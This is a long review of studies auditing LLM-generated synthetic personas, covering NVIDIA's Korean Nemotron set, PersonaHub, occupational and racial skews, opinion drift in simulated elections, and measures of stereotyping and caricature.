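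Something besides the assumptions NVIDIA disclosed probably flattened the occupations. NVIDIA's *Nemotron Personas Dataset for locale*, the card for an extended version of the Korean edition, states that sex, income, education and degree subject each influence occupation independently, without interactions. A model built this way can still put the right number of women among machine operators. It would miss, for example, a gap between men and women that is wider among engineering graduates than among arts graduates. Bae suggests that the cause was NVIDIA's design choices, the language model's tendencies or the sampling software's default settings, but cannot tell from outside which it was.

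### Other countries and PersonaHub

Bae repeated the occupation check on six other national editions with a simpler rule, under which an occupation fails if the share of women among its personas is less than 0.8 or more than 1.25 times the official share. Five of ten occupations failed in the US edition. The worst was construction labourers, where women make up about half of the personas but only about 4% of real workers. Four of eight groups failed in India, four of seven in Singapore, one of six in Brazil and none of six in France, compared with four of nine in Korea. In Japan, where the personas' jobs could only be matched to industries, two of seven failed.

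These counts cannot be used to rank the editions by quality. The French edition has only eight distinct job labels, and Bae compared them in six broad groups, so errors within a group can cancel out. Merging the Korean occupations into six groups cut the number of flags from four to two.

The independence assumptions also differ from country to country. For the US edition, NVIDIA assumes that occupation does not depend on location once education, age and sex are known. That assumption would not alert a user to a problem with how the personas represent women on building sites. For Japan, NVIDIA assumes that occupation does not depend on education once prefecture and sex are known. Taken literally, this means that male doctors in a prefecture have the same spread of education as male cleaners there. NVIDIA makes a similar assumption for Singapore once district, age and sex are known. A user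 can therefore learn from a card which comparisons to avoid, but can't assume that the others are sound.

PersonaHub did worse than the Korean edition on sex and occupation, with a V ratio of 0.35 against US figures. This evidence is thin, because only 1,591 of the one million "elite" personas Bae searched clearly stated both a sex and one of four occupations. PersonaHub also never claimed to represent the US population.

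### How the choice of reference changes the result

The second audit's result looks much more favorable. In *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, Song and Hong (2026) compared the set's joint distribution of sex, six age groups and 17 provinces (204 cells) with South Korea's resident register for April 2026, the month NVIDIA released the set. The TVD was 0.0181, so the share of adults in any group defined by these three attributes is off by at most 1.81 percentage points, the margin of error of a random survey of about 2,900 people.

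Song and Hong compare this number with two benchmarks, and the Korean edition falls between them. A set that matched all three marginals but treated the attributes as independent would have a TVD of 0.0520. A set of a million people drawn at random from the register's distribution would have a TVD of about 0.0051 by chance alone.

But the result depends heavily on which official statistics one uses. The TVD was only 0.0056 against the 2024 census of Korean nationals, within the range that a random draw of a million people would produce, but 0.0142 against the 2024 census of everyone living in Korea, including foreign residents. All three counts are valid, but they cover different populations. The register includes Koreans who live abroad and leaves out foreigners, while the census of nationals leaves out both groups.

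The date matters about as much. Song and Hong compared the set with the register in 19 different months and got TVDs ranging from 0.0075, in January and February 2025, to 0.0222. Between January 2025 and April 2026 the register changed by 0.0160, more than twice its smallest distance from the personas. Much of this change is due to ageing. People aged 70 and over make up 15.2% of the set. Their share of registered adults was also 15.2% in January 2025, but rose to 16.3% by April 2026. Someone who checked the set only against the later register might conclude that the generator underrepresents old people, when the more likely explanation is that NVIDIA used older statistics. The dataset card does not give the date or the definition of the population behind its figures. Any persona set goes out of date as the population changes, and this happens quickly in a country with as few births as Korea.

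### Raking

Survey researchers often correct these mismatches by weighting, so that some respondents count for more than one person and others for less. Raking finds the weights when only the marginals are known. Suppose 60% of a persona set are women and the true share is 50%. The researcher multiplies the weight of every woman by 50/60 and of every man by 50/40. This corrects the sex ratio but may disturb the age distribution, so the researcher next adjusts the age groups, then the provinces, then sex again. The adjustments get smaller each round, and the process stops when all the marginals match the official figures.

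Raking the Korean edition to the April 2026 register cut the TVD from 0.0181 to 0.0073. The weights ranged only from 0.91 to 1.09, so no persona counted for much more than another. Raking also made the choice of date less important, shrinking the spread between the best and worst of the 19 months to about a fifth of what it had been.

Raking cannot supply a missing association. In the invented population, the odds that an engineer is a woman are 2 to 8, and the odds for everyone else are 48 to 42, so the odds ratio is 0.22. In the persona set, both odds are even, so the ratio is 1. Raking multiplies the weights of all women by one factor and the weights of all engineers by another, which leaves this ratio unchanged. It wouldn't change this persona set at all, because both marginals are already correct.

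Researchers who have the official joint counts can instead weight each cell separately, which survey statisticians call poststratification. This makes the TVD zero by construction if no cell is empty. The smallest of Song and Hong's 204 cells held 246 personas, so the method worked. Using single years of age instead of age groups produced 2,754 cells, of which 25 were empty. Neither method corrects occupation, degree subject or military service, because the weights aren't based on them.

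### Why the two audits agree

The two audits cover the same million records, but both can be right because they looked at different attributes. Governments publish full counts of people by sex, age and province, and NVIDIA documents no independence assumption for that combination. Bae deliberately chose combinations for which NVIDIA had disclosed shortcuts. Song and Hong say their small distances do not extend to other attributes, and they cite Bae's results as evidence.

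The choice of measure makes the gap look wider. Under Bae's automatic rules, the set contains 71,283 machine operators, and the share of women among them is about 20 points too high, a surplus of roughly 14,000 women, or 1.4% of the whole set. An error that triples the number of women in an occupation can therefore be smaller, as a share of the population, than the 1.81 points that Song and Hong report for age, sex and province. The error matters more to a researcher describing machine operators than to one describing Koreans in general.

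The audits also do not disagree about what the personas are good for. Bae recommends the Korean edition for testing software and prompts, and advises against using it to estimate the attitudes of real Koreans. Song and Hong say a demographic match is necessary but not sufficient for valid answers. Their 1.81 points would limit the error in a simulated survey only if the personas in each cell gave the same answers, on average, as the real people in that cell. They did not test this assumption, and they cite earlier studies that cast doubt on it.

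### From the right people to the right answers

Simulated survey answers do seem to be more accurate when the personas match the real population's demographics better. In *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*, Lee, Perelli and colleagues (2026) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, write personas from real people's records and then answer survey questions as them. For each demographic group in the US General Social Survey, they measured how far 30 personas differed from the real group on other attributes, such as education and income, and how far the simulated answers were from the real ones. Across groups, the two errors had a correlation of 0.63. The rank correlation was 0.32, so a few badly matched groups may account for much of the relationship.

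They also directly tested the effect of matching. With personas from a different survey, whose demographics the model had to guess, the simulated answers had an average total variation distance (TVD) of 0.184 from the real ones. When they used the people's true demographics to assign the personas to groups, the average TVD fell to 0.159. But it was lower still, at 0.151, when they gave the model only a single fact, such as the respondent's sex, and no persona.

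In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) selected 640 of the Korean personas, four for every combination of sex, age group, education and region. They had GPT-6-sol, an OpenAI model from 2026, answer eight policy questions from national surveys as each persona. The share of personas choosing a given option differed from the real share by an average of 29 percentage points across demographic groups. For example, 11% of the personas preferred tax benefits to cash as government support for marriage and childbirth, compared with 56% of the public.

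The 640 personas were balanced by design and not in proportion to the population, so part of the error could have come from the wrong mix of people. Jang and colleagues checked this on the four environmental questions by weighting the personas to the survey's joint distribution of sex, age, education and region. The average error fell only from 25.0 points to 24.2, so nearly all of it came from how the model answered as the personas.

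Jang and colleagues then removed the generator model and built 498 simulated citizens from the records of real survey respondents. The records came from a 2017 project in which a panel of Korean citizens deliberated on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. The organizers drew the panel from respondents to their first survey and published that survey's records. Each simulated citizen was given one respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party. The researchers sampled respondents to match the real panel on sex, age and initial opinion about the reactors, but did not tell the models that opinion. Among panel members who took a side, 57% had wanted construction to resume. Among the simulated citizens, the figure ranged from 29% to 89%, depending on which of six models simulated them.

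## Whose traits do LLM-written personas overrepresent?

When a language model chooses a persona's traits, it produces some kinds of people far more often than they occur in the population. This skew is easiest to measure in demographics, but it also affects the personas' opinions, which depend on both who is in the set and how the model describes them.

### One kind of worker per job

Van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Generating the Modal Worker*, had GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium write profiles of people in 41 US occupations, such as nurse, chef and truck driver. The prompt gave only the occupation and country, and the model had to supply a name, age, gender, ethnicity, salary, motivations and a short biography. They sent each request separately so that a model could not see its earlier answers and balance them. They collected 10,000 profiles per occupation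 from each model except DeepSeek, which provided 1,000 because of limits on access. They report a total of over 1.5 million profiles, but these numbers add up to about 1.27 million. They compared the profiles with 2023 figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.

To measure variety within an occupation, they used Shannon entropy,

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i,

where p_i is the share of people in group i. With two genders, H is 1 for an even split, about 0.47 for a 90–10 split, and 0 if everyone has the same gender. With four racial or ethnic groups, the maximum is 2.

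The models' profiles showed less gender variety within occupations than real workforces do. Average gender entropy was 0.66 for real occupations, while the models' averages ranged from 0.15 for Mistral to 0.45 for Gemini. In the median occupation, DeepSeek and Mistral gave every profile the same gender, and GPT-4 gave 99% of profiles the same gender.

The majority gender among a model's personas for an occupation is usually also the majority among real workers, but in 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation it was the minority. In 20 of these 27 cases, the job is mostly male in reality but mostly female among the personas. Women are 23% of real chefs, but between 59% and 100% of the chefs each model wrote. Gemini made 85% of its software developers and 78% of its engineers women, compared with 20% and 15% in reality. Van der Linden and colleagues suspect that Google's efforts to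 make its models' output more diverse are responsible, which is plausible but hard to check from outside the company.

The models differ more on race. Average entropy was between 0.62 and 0.83 for GPT-4, DeepSeek and Mistral, compared with about 1.3 in reality. Gemini's was close to the real figure, at 1.26, but entropy measures only how evenly people are spread across groups, not whether each group's share is correct. In the median occupation, Gemini's share of White workers was 44 percentage points too low, the largest such gap of the four models. Gemini also made 99.9% of its housekeepers Hispanic.

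### Shifts and exaggerations

A model can get an occupation wrong in two ways. It might add the same number of women to every job, or it might make mostly female jobs even more female and mostly male jobs even more male. Van der Linden and colleagues separate the two with a logistic regression across occupations, which has the form

logit(m) = α + β(b − b̃).

Here b is a group's real share of an occupation, b̃ is its share in the median occupation, and m is its share among the personas. Using the logit of m, ln(m / (1 − m)), keeps the predicted shares between 0 and 1. The intercept α gives the uniform shift. For women, with all four models pooled, α is −0.85, which converts to a share of 30% in an occupation where 36% of real workers are women, a shift of −6 percentage points. The slope β gives the exaggeration. The team converts it to a scale on which 1 means that occupations differ from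 each other as much among the personas as in reality. The models exaggerate the differences if the converted slope is above 1 and shrink them if it is below 1.

| Group | Average gap, all occupations (points) | Shift in the median occupation (points) | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | −31 | −32.1 | 2.13 |
| Black | −9 | −10.8 | 0.11 |
| Hispanic | +17 | +9.4 | 1.43 |
| Asian | +12 | +3.4 | 3.10 |
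| Women | slightly positive | −6.1 | 1.17 |

The shortage of Black workers is the most consistent result. The shift is between −10.6 and −11.1 points in every model, and only about 11% of real workers in the median occupation are Black, so almost no personas in a typical occupation are Black. The slope is low because Black personas are nearly absent from most jobs, not because the models are even-handed. GPT-4's Black personas were mainly in a few jobs, such as security guard and bus driver.

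The shortage of White workers among the personas is partly an artefact of labelling. US labour statistics treat Hispanic origin separately from race, and count most Hispanic workers as White too. The models could give a persona several labels but did so less than 1% of the time. Most Hispanic workers are therefore counted twice in the statistics, while almost all personas are counted once, which is largely why the four average gaps add up to −11 instead of zero. If the audit had also counted most Hispanic personas as White, the White shortfall would have been much smaller. This labelling difference doesn't affect the Hispanic surplus, which is extreme in some jobs. In all four models, the Hispanic share of housekeepers is about 48 points higher among the personas than in reality.

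Asian people are overrepresented on average, but the surplus comes from a minority of occupations. The Asian share is 87 percentage points too high among Mistral's biologists and 82 points too high among DeepSeek's librarians. In the median occupation, GPT-4, Mistral and DeepSeek underrepresent Asian workers by 3 to 4 points, and only Gemini overrepresents them.

It is unclear whether the models overrepresent or underrepresent women. In the median occupation, GPT-4, Mistral and DeepSeek have 7 to 11 points too many women and Gemini has 8 too few, yet the pooled estimate is −6. Gemini also reversed the real majority most often, usually in favour of women. The evidence for exaggeration is stronger, since the slope is above 1 in all four models, though only barely in Gemini.

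The models also base pay on occupation, with little or no difference between men and women. They rank occupations by salary fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.73 to 0.80. But across the occupations with usable data, real men earn a median of $7,592 more than real women, while the median gap was zero in three models and $750 in Gemini. A persona set can therefore exaggerate how much men and women differ in the jobs they hold while erasing the difference in what they earn in those jobs.

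### Inventing a person from a personality test

In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) gave the models even less information. They showed five models only the answers from 826 completed personality questionnaires and asked them to describe the person who gave each set of answers, including age, gender, sexual orientation, race, religion, occupation, politics and location. The questionnaire has 24 yes-or-no questions, six each on extraversion, neuroticism, "psychoticism" (a trait associated with aggression and antisocial behaviour) and the tendency to give socially desirable answers. GPT-4o had filled in the questionnaires for an earlier study, in simulations based on a group that was 79% female and about 19 years old on average.

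| Generator model | Women | Non-binary | White | Conservative | Progressive | Agnostic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 91% | 0.1% | 89% | 0% | 16% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 29% | 99% | 0.1% | 35% | 85% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88% | 3% | 62% | 0.6% | 9% | 99.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% | 65% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22% | 0.02% | 99% | 43% | 37% | 37% |

All five models were given the same questionnaire answers, so the differences between rows come from the models. Sampling noise does not explain them, because ten repetitions gave nearly the same percentages. There is no correct figure for how many of these people should be conservative, since the answers were themselves simulated. But two models cannot both be right when one describes the 826 respondents as 91% women and the other includes no women.

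Across models, the average persona was between 28 and 32 years old, lived in a large US city or London, and worked in a field such as technology, finance or design. No persona was Muslim or Jewish, and at most 1% of any model's personas were Black.

The absence of Black personas here matches the occupational audit, but White personas made up 62% to 100% of the people, whereas the audit found White workers underrepresented when the prompt named a US occupation. The comparison is loose because GPT-4o and GPT-4 are different models, but it suggests that a correction developed for one task could worsen the results of another.

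When Amidei and colleagues had each persona take the personality questionnaire, the scores nevertheless stayed close to the originals. For example, average extraversion was 2.16 out of 6 for GPT-4o's personas and 2.26 in the input. A researcher who checked only whether the personas expressed the intended personality would approve all five sets.

The team then changed the answers so that everyone had the maximum psychoticism score. The share of non-binary personas rose from 29% to 89% in GPT-4o and from 3% to 97% in Claude. In Llama 3.1 70B, the share of men rose from 78% to 94%, and in GPT-3.5 gender barely changed. Amidei and colleagues know of no research linking psychoticism to being LGBTQ+, and they worry that the models are associating a minority with pathology. Maximizing neuroticism had milder effects, although all five models made the personas more progressive.

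### Asking for a list, and asking for diversity

*Deus Ex Machina and Personas from Large Language Models* (Salminen, Liu and colleagues, 2024), one of the first systematic studies of LLM-written personas, used GPT-4 to write 450 personas of people addicted to alcohol, opioids, gambling, online shopping or social media. Repeating a single request had produced nearly identical personas, so the researchers asked for lists of 30 short sketches and had the model expand each one. The prompt did not specify gender for 150 of the personas, and exactly half of those were women.

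This is very different from the 99% that GPT-4 reached in the occupational audit. The two studies differ in several ways, but a likely reason is that a model writing a list has the earlier personas in its context and can alternate between men and women. Occupations can still differ by gender when the totals are balanced. In Salminen and colleagues' set, men were more likely to be construction workers or software developers, and women were more likely to be nurses or event planners. Software that infers nationality from names placed 86% of the personas in the United States, which the prompt had not mentioned. Names are weak evidence of nationality, but a skew this large is unlikely to come from the software alone.

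Cao, Thomas and Acuna Agost (2026), in *When LLMs Imagine People*, also asked for lists and explicitly requested variety with the prompt "Brainstorm 20 diverse user profiles". They collected 10,000 personas from each of 12 models and calculated Cramér's V, the measure of association used in the Korean audit, for 16 pairs of attributes. Each pair combined a name, gender, ethnicity or sexual orientation with a social class, education, occupation or interest. They rescaled V so that a score of 1 marks the threshold for a large effect.

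Newer models did not do better. GPT-3.5 averaged 0.80 and GPT-4o 0.68, but GPT-5 averaged 0.95. Occupation was closely tied to identity in most models. For instance, 26% of bisexual and 17% of heterosexual personas from the GPT-5 family worked in IT and software, compared with 8% and 10% from OpenAI's earlier models. Instructing the models to represent diverse people and avoid stereotypes did not significantly reduce any of the 16 associations.

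But Cao and colleagues have no reference population, and jobs are associated with gender and ethnicity in real populations too, so a score of zero would be unrealistic. The association can also be too weak, as it was between sex and occupation in NVIDIA's Korean personas. The audit therefore shows that GPT-5 associates jobs with identity more strongly than GPT-4o does, but not which model is closer to reality.

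### Overrepresented compared with whom?

In *Who Should Be Generated?*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) had six frontier models each invent a US chief executive 30 times. Women made up between 77% and 100% of each model's executives. How much this overrepresents women depends on the reference population, since they are 33% of actual US chief executives and 49.8% of US residents.

Zheng and colleagues argue against using the labour statistics by default. An invented executive isn't sampled from real executives, and the real figure reflects discrimination and unequal access to the job, so anyone who wants models to reproduce it should say why. For invented characters in general, they prefer the resident population as the target. They compared 51,840 characters in six roles and 12 places with that target, using a divergence measure that runs from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap).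 The models scored between 0.51 and 0.61. When the team switched to a target that gave every category an equal share, the divergence for a given role and place changed by 0.28 to 0.36 on average, roughly half the original score.

This argument is good for stories and illustrations but weaker for persona sets. Zheng and colleagues accept that someone simulating a workforce should match workforce figures. A researcher whose personas represent the executives who will use an assistant is simulating a workforce, so 77% women is far too many. For a researcher who only wants to find out whether the assistant fails some executives, the surplus of women matters less than whether the few men in the set are varied enough.

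PersonaHub is an obvious candidate for this kind of audit because researchers draw simulated users from it, but nobody appears to have published a demographic breakdown of its personas. One difficulty is that its descriptions are very short, so Bae's check of sex and occupation could use very few of them. An auditor could have a language model infer the missing traits, but the results would then reflect that model's guesses as well as PersonaHub's contents. Similarly, when a benchmark expands PersonaHub seeds into full profiles, most of the demographics come from the model that expands them.

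Even explicit fields can be wrong. In the corpus of simulated buyers described in *Demand-Side Measurement for Generative Engine Optimization*, 10.9% of about a million personas had a stated age below 13. Their search queries, such as one for stacking blocks for a one-year-old, showed that most were parents or other carers.

### Opinions drift as the model writes more

In *LLM Generated Persona Is a Promise with a Catch*, a team at Columbia University tested what a generator model's additions do to a persona's opinions. They built personas in four tiers:

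- Meta personas have an age, sex, race and state, which the team sampled from the joint distribution in US census data. No language model writes any of it.
- Objective tabular personas add facts such as income, education and occupation, which a model chooses from fixed census categories.
- Subjective tabular personas also have a political affiliation, leisure interests and similar traits, which the model writes in its own words.
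- Descriptive personas are free-form portraits that the model writes from the census facts.

The team sampled 1,000 people per state and had six open models, including Llama 3.1 70B, expand them into about a million personas in total. A simulator model then received each persona with a multiple-choice question and picked the answer that best suited the persona.

The first tests simulated US presidential elections. When Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the personas and voted as them in the 2024 election, the meta personas came closest to the real result. The vote moved towards the Democrats with each tier, until they won every state, whereas Donald Trump actually won 31 of the 50. The same shift appeared for 2016 and 2020, even though the models' training data probably included those results.

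To put a number on the error, the team used an alignment score,

1 − W(p̂, p),

where p̂ is the simulated distribution of answers, p is the real one and W is the Wasserstein distance between them. With two candidates, W is just the gap between the simulated and real vote shares. If 70% of a state's personas and 48% of its voters chose the Democrat, the score would be 1 − 0.22 = 0.78.

The Columbia team also had each model vote as the personas that the other models had written, and found the same kind of bias. If the simulator and the census facts stay the same and only the added text changes, then the added text must cause the drift. But the error may not come entirely from the generator model. A generator might write too many Democrats, which would make the set itself unrepresentative. Or it might write that a woman loves her community, and the simulator might wrongly treat this as a sign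 of how she votes. The first explanation fits the subjective tabular personas well, because the model fills in their political affiliation directly. Both explanations are plausible for the portraits.

The drift extends beyond elections. The team wrote 20 questions about climate, consumer choices, education, entertainment and technology. With more model-written content, the personas increasingly chose an expensive green car over a cheaper, less green one, rated a liberal arts degree as more valuable than one in science and engineering, and preferred *La La Land* to *Transformers*. No real people answered these questions, so the results cannot show which tier was right.

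OpinionQA does allow a comparison because it includes real answers to Pew survey questions. The team used its first 500 questions, which cover 15 topics, and again concluded that model-written content increases bias, though the size of the tier's effect varied by topic. This fits Lee and colleagues' result that a single true fact about a respondent worked better than a full persona.

Sentiment-analysis software also rated the profiles as more positive and more subjective the more of them a model had written, and it rated the portraits most positive of all. Words such as "love", "proud", "family" and "community" were common in them, and references to hardship were scarce. Salminen and colleagues had noticed a similar pattern in their 450 personas of people with addictions, whom GPT-4 often described as hardworking, caring or talented, and never as bad people.

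The Columbia team suggests that this cheerfulness helps explain the political drift. That may be true, but the only evidence is that the two increase together. A direct test would rewrite the portraits in a neutral or gloomy tone, keep the facts the same, and rerun the election. The team tried several prompts telling the simulator to be neutral and avoid stereotypes, but these made no substantial difference.

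Language models don't all drift in the same direction. The team found one exception, Yi-34B, which leaned strongly to the right in a simulation of the 2020 election. In the personality study, the two Llama models also made at least a third of their personas conservative, while the other three models made almost none.

### How much of this holds for newer models

Most of these findings come from models released between 2023 and 2025. The finding closest to being replicated on current models is the surplus of women in high-status jobs, which Zheng and colleagues found in all six frontier models they tested. The skew toward young, educated people also appears in a set from November 2026. Doan and colleagues report that the personas in *PersonaFactory* are concentrated among students and technology workers, although some of that may come from the team's own lists and rules rather than from the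 models. Nobody seems to have repeated the racial audit, the personality study or the four-tier election on 2026 models. GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o in the brainstorming audit, so newer models may still have these problems.

For opinions, the newer evidence mostly concerns simulator models. In *Population Fidelity*, Da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026) gave models short demographic profiles based on the World Values Survey, with no invented detail, and asked about happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and trust. The models included GPT-5.6 Terra, two versions of Gemma 4, some older models, and versions fine-tuned on German or Mexican survey answers. The researchers compared simulated and real answer distributions for each of up to 687 demographic groups. Median accuracy was fairly high, at about 0.83 out of 1.

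They then checked whether groups that resembled each other in the survey also did so in the simulation. They calculated how far apart each pair of groups' answers were, once for real people and once for simulated people, and took the rank correlation between the two lists of distances. The median correlation was about 0.06, so the simulated differences between groups were almost unrelated to the real ones. This correlation was the weakest part of the result in 159 of the 164 combinations of model version, question and method. Even when simulated groups differed as much overall as the real ones, the differences were usually between the wrong groups.

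The pattern of errors also varied by model and topic, so a researcher cannot measure one model's lean on one question and use it to correct other models or questions. Moving every persona's politics ten points to the right might bring the average close to the real one, but the simulated differences between young and old people, or employed and unemployed people, would be as wrong as before.

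## Do LLM-written personas reduce people to stereotypes?

A simulated population is stereotyped when it exaggerates the differences between real groups and understates the differences within them. Real groups differ on average on many questions, so a simulation isn't stereotyped just because its groups differ.

Suppose a population has two equally sized groups, A and B, and everyone answers a question on a scale from 1 to 5.

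| | Real people | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| Mean answer, group A | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Mean answer, group B | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| Standard deviation within each group | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Variance between groups | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| Variance within groups | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| Total variance | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Share of variance explained by group | 4% | 92% |

The total variance is the sum of the two parts,

σ² = σ_w² + (μ_B − μ_A)² / 4,

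where σ_w is the standard deviation within each group and the μs are the group means. The average answer is 3 in both populations and the total variance is nearly the same, so a researcher who checked only those two numbers would find nothing wrong. But a real person's group says almost nothing about their answer, while a simulated person's group nearly determines it. If answers are normally distributed, a random real member of B scores higher than a random real member of A 61% of the time. Among the simulated people, this happens practically every time.

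Statisticians call the share in the last row eta-squared, or η². It rises when the gap between groups widens or when the spread within groups shrinks. If the simulator had kept the real means and only shrunk the standard deviation within each group to 0.3, the share would still have risen from 4% to 31%, so it helps to look at the gap between groups as well.

*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared real and simulated answers to two surveys, the General Social Survey in the US and the World Values Survey in 63 countries, using η², the share of variation in answers that a trait explains. The study gave four models the demographics of real respondents, so an unrepresentative mix of personas can't explain the results. Political views account for about 10% of the variation in real Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60–69% in the models' answers. For confidence in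 banks, they account for 1.5% of the variation in real answers and up to 67% in the models'.

These are extreme cases. Across all pairs of a question and a demographic attribute, the median excess was between 3 and 14 percentage points, depending on the model, survey and prompt (excluding one run in which 85% of the output was unusable). The gaps between groups also grew by a factor of two to four, so the models did more than shrink the variation within groups. Yet when Chen and colleagues asked for a probability for each answer, the models came close to the overall distribution of American opinion, so the totals looked fine, as they did in the invented example.

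Exaggeration is a problem mainly because the models also often rank the groups in the wrong order. When Chen and colleagues used the simulated answers to find the group that held an attitude most strongly, they got the wrong group in half of the US cases and most of the cross-cultural ones.

### Marked words and caricature

Two 2023 papers from Stanford University introduced methods that later studies still use. The first, *Marked Personas* (Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky, 2023), used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write 2,700 self-descriptions of people from 15 groups, each a combination of race and gender, with prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself."

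The word "marked" in the title comes from linguistics, where a category is marked if people tend to name it explicitly and unmarked if they treat it as the default. American texts, for example, often mention that someone is Black but seldom that someone is White. Cheng and colleagues took "White" and "man" as the defaults and looked for words that were significantly more common in another group's descriptions. For a group such as Asian women, a word had to pass this test against both White personas and men.

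Personas of Asian women used words such as "petite" and "delicate". Middle Eastern personas had words about religion, and the words for nonbinary personas were mostly about gender itself, such as "identity" and "norms". A classifier could identify a GPT-4 persona's group 96% of the time, even with explicit references to race and gender removed.

Some of this separation reflects real differences, since "blonde" was a marked word for White personas and White people are blonde more often. Comparing the personas with human writing is therefore more informative. In an earlier study, Black and White Americans described themselves in response to the same kind of prompt. The models' descriptions contained more words from a published list of racial stereotypes than these self-descriptions did, but only the flattering or neutral ones, such as "tall" and "athletic". The list didn't work well for GPT-3.5,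 whose White personas contained more of the words stereotypically associated with Black people than its Black personas did. This is one reason to look for marked words instead of using a fixed list.

*CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) defines caricature by two conditions. The first is individuation: a classifier can distinguish the persona's text from what the model writes for an unspecified "person" on the same topic. The second is exaggeration, scored from 0 (the text resembles the unspecified person's comment on the topic) to 1 (it resembles what the persona says when the prompt gives no topic). A nonbinary persona that responds to a question about computers by talking about gender identity would score high on exaggeration.

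In simulated online forums, GPT-4 caricatured nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas the most. Broad topics such as health produced more caricature than specific ones such as overcoming a fear of driving, probably because a specific topic gives the model something to write about besides the persona's identity. Prompt writers can therefore reduce caricature with little effort by asking more specific questions.

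A low score does not rule out stereotypes. Women scored low, but one simulated woman posted about how happy she was with her new vacuum cleaner. The method also compares the model's texts only with each other, so it can't measure how far they are from what real people would write. Both papers argue that caricature makes a group's members look alike, but they concentrate on differences between groups, and neither compares the variation within groups with the variation among real people.

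### Comparing simulated groups with real ones

In *Large language models that replace human participants*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) compared LLM answers with answers from members of a demographic group and from outsiders imitating a member. They recruited 3,200 people in the US and covered 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. The questions were open-ended, on subjects such as immigration or what it is like to be a woman in American society. For each identity and question, they collected 100 answers from each of four models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two small open models).

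This let them test for what they call misportrayal, in which the model's answers are closer to outsiders' imitations of a group than to members' own answers. On the question about life in American society, six measures of similarity and four models gave 24 comparisons per identity. The models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 23 of the 24 for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for nonbinary people. On political questions, which had 48 comparisons per identity, the count was 32 for nonbinary people and 27 for people with impaired vision, but only 15 for White people. They found no such effect when the task was to judge whether a message was toxic.

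Speaking about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned not being able to fully see pictures of crowds at the border, which reads like an outsider's imitation. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the fact that people rarely state their own identity when they write, so a phrase like "person with impaired vision" mostly appears in text about such people, much of it by others. This would also explain the result for White people, who seldom mention their own race.

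The models' answers were also less varied than the members' for nearly every identity and measure. Across 100 answers, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 tended to cover only three points of a five-point scale. Participants placed their own answers on this scale, but GPT-3.5 rated the models' answers, so some of the difference in variety may come from the rater. However, the models' answers were also less varied on measures that compared the texts directly. For example, when writing as nonbinary people, the models often described the same difficulty with others ignoring their pronouns, while one nonbinary participant wrote about using both he/him and they/them.

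*A Tale of Two Identities* (Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares whole self-descriptions from people and LLMs. The researchers asked 126 Americans six open questions about topics such as their values and their average day. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 then answered the same questions while playing people with the same demographics. Each model did this with four levels of detail in the prompt, from race alone to a full profile, for a total of 1,512 personas (126 × 3 × 4).

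The diversity score for a racial group is the average distance between every pair of text embeddings in that group. The table lists the scores for prompts that stated only race.

| Group | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| White | 1.68 | 1.92 |
| Black | 1.39 | 1.88 |
| Hispanic | 1.19 | 1.97 |
| Asian | 1.11 | 1.86 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 1.10 | 1.91 |

Real people varied about equally within each group. The White personas had 12% less variety than real White people, but the Asian personas had 40% less than real Asian people. Average diversity across the whole set would understate the loss of variety in the groups where it is largest.

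This comparison puts the models at a disadvantage, because the participants could draw on their whole lives while the personas were written from one word. However, adding age, gender, occupation, nationality and relationship status helped only a little. Average diversity ranged from 1.62 to 1.71 across the four kinds of prompt, compared with 1.91 for people. One participant, a Black woman in her early fifties who managed engineering projects, described herself as a single parent of five who volunteers as a patient advocate and spends too much time in doctors' offices. Given her full profile, GPT-4o wrote about resilience and about being the only woman and person of colour in the room.

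The evidence on differences between groups is less clear. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues report a novelty score of 0.29 for Asian personas and 0.04 for Asian participants, which they read as a sign that the models make racial groups too different. But the score is twice the gap between the average distance within a group and the average distance in the whole collection. That gap widens when groups are far apart, but also when one group is more uniform than the rest.

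The vocabulary is better evidence of stereotyping. Hispanic personas mentioned their "abuela" and Asian personas mentioned "kimchi", while words such as "people", "work" and "life" were prominent in the human answers from every racial group. Part of this difference may be due to the prompt, which named the persona's race, while the questions that participants answered did not mention race.

### Why a flattering description can be a stereotype

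The models' texts in that study were also more positive than the participants' for every group. On a sentiment scale from −1 to 1, the Hispanic personas averaged 0.94 and the Hispanic participants 0.74. Developers may see this as a success because the personas don't insult anyone.

A persona set can be stereotyped even when its words are kind. "Resilient" is a compliment, and it is true of many Black women. But in the texts that Cheng and colleagues collected for *Marked Personas*, "resilient" and "resilience" appeared mainly in descriptions of Black women and other women of colour. The model had no other information about these women, so it based the praise on their group. *Marked Personas* also cites research that links the ideal of the strong Black woman to psychological distress and poor health, partly because the ideal implies that she should be able to bear hardship.

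Reversing a stereotype can have the same effect. In GPT-3.5's personas, "independent" was a distinguishing word for women but not for men. Cheng and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's attempts to reduce bias produced such words, but they couldn't check because the company had not published its methods.

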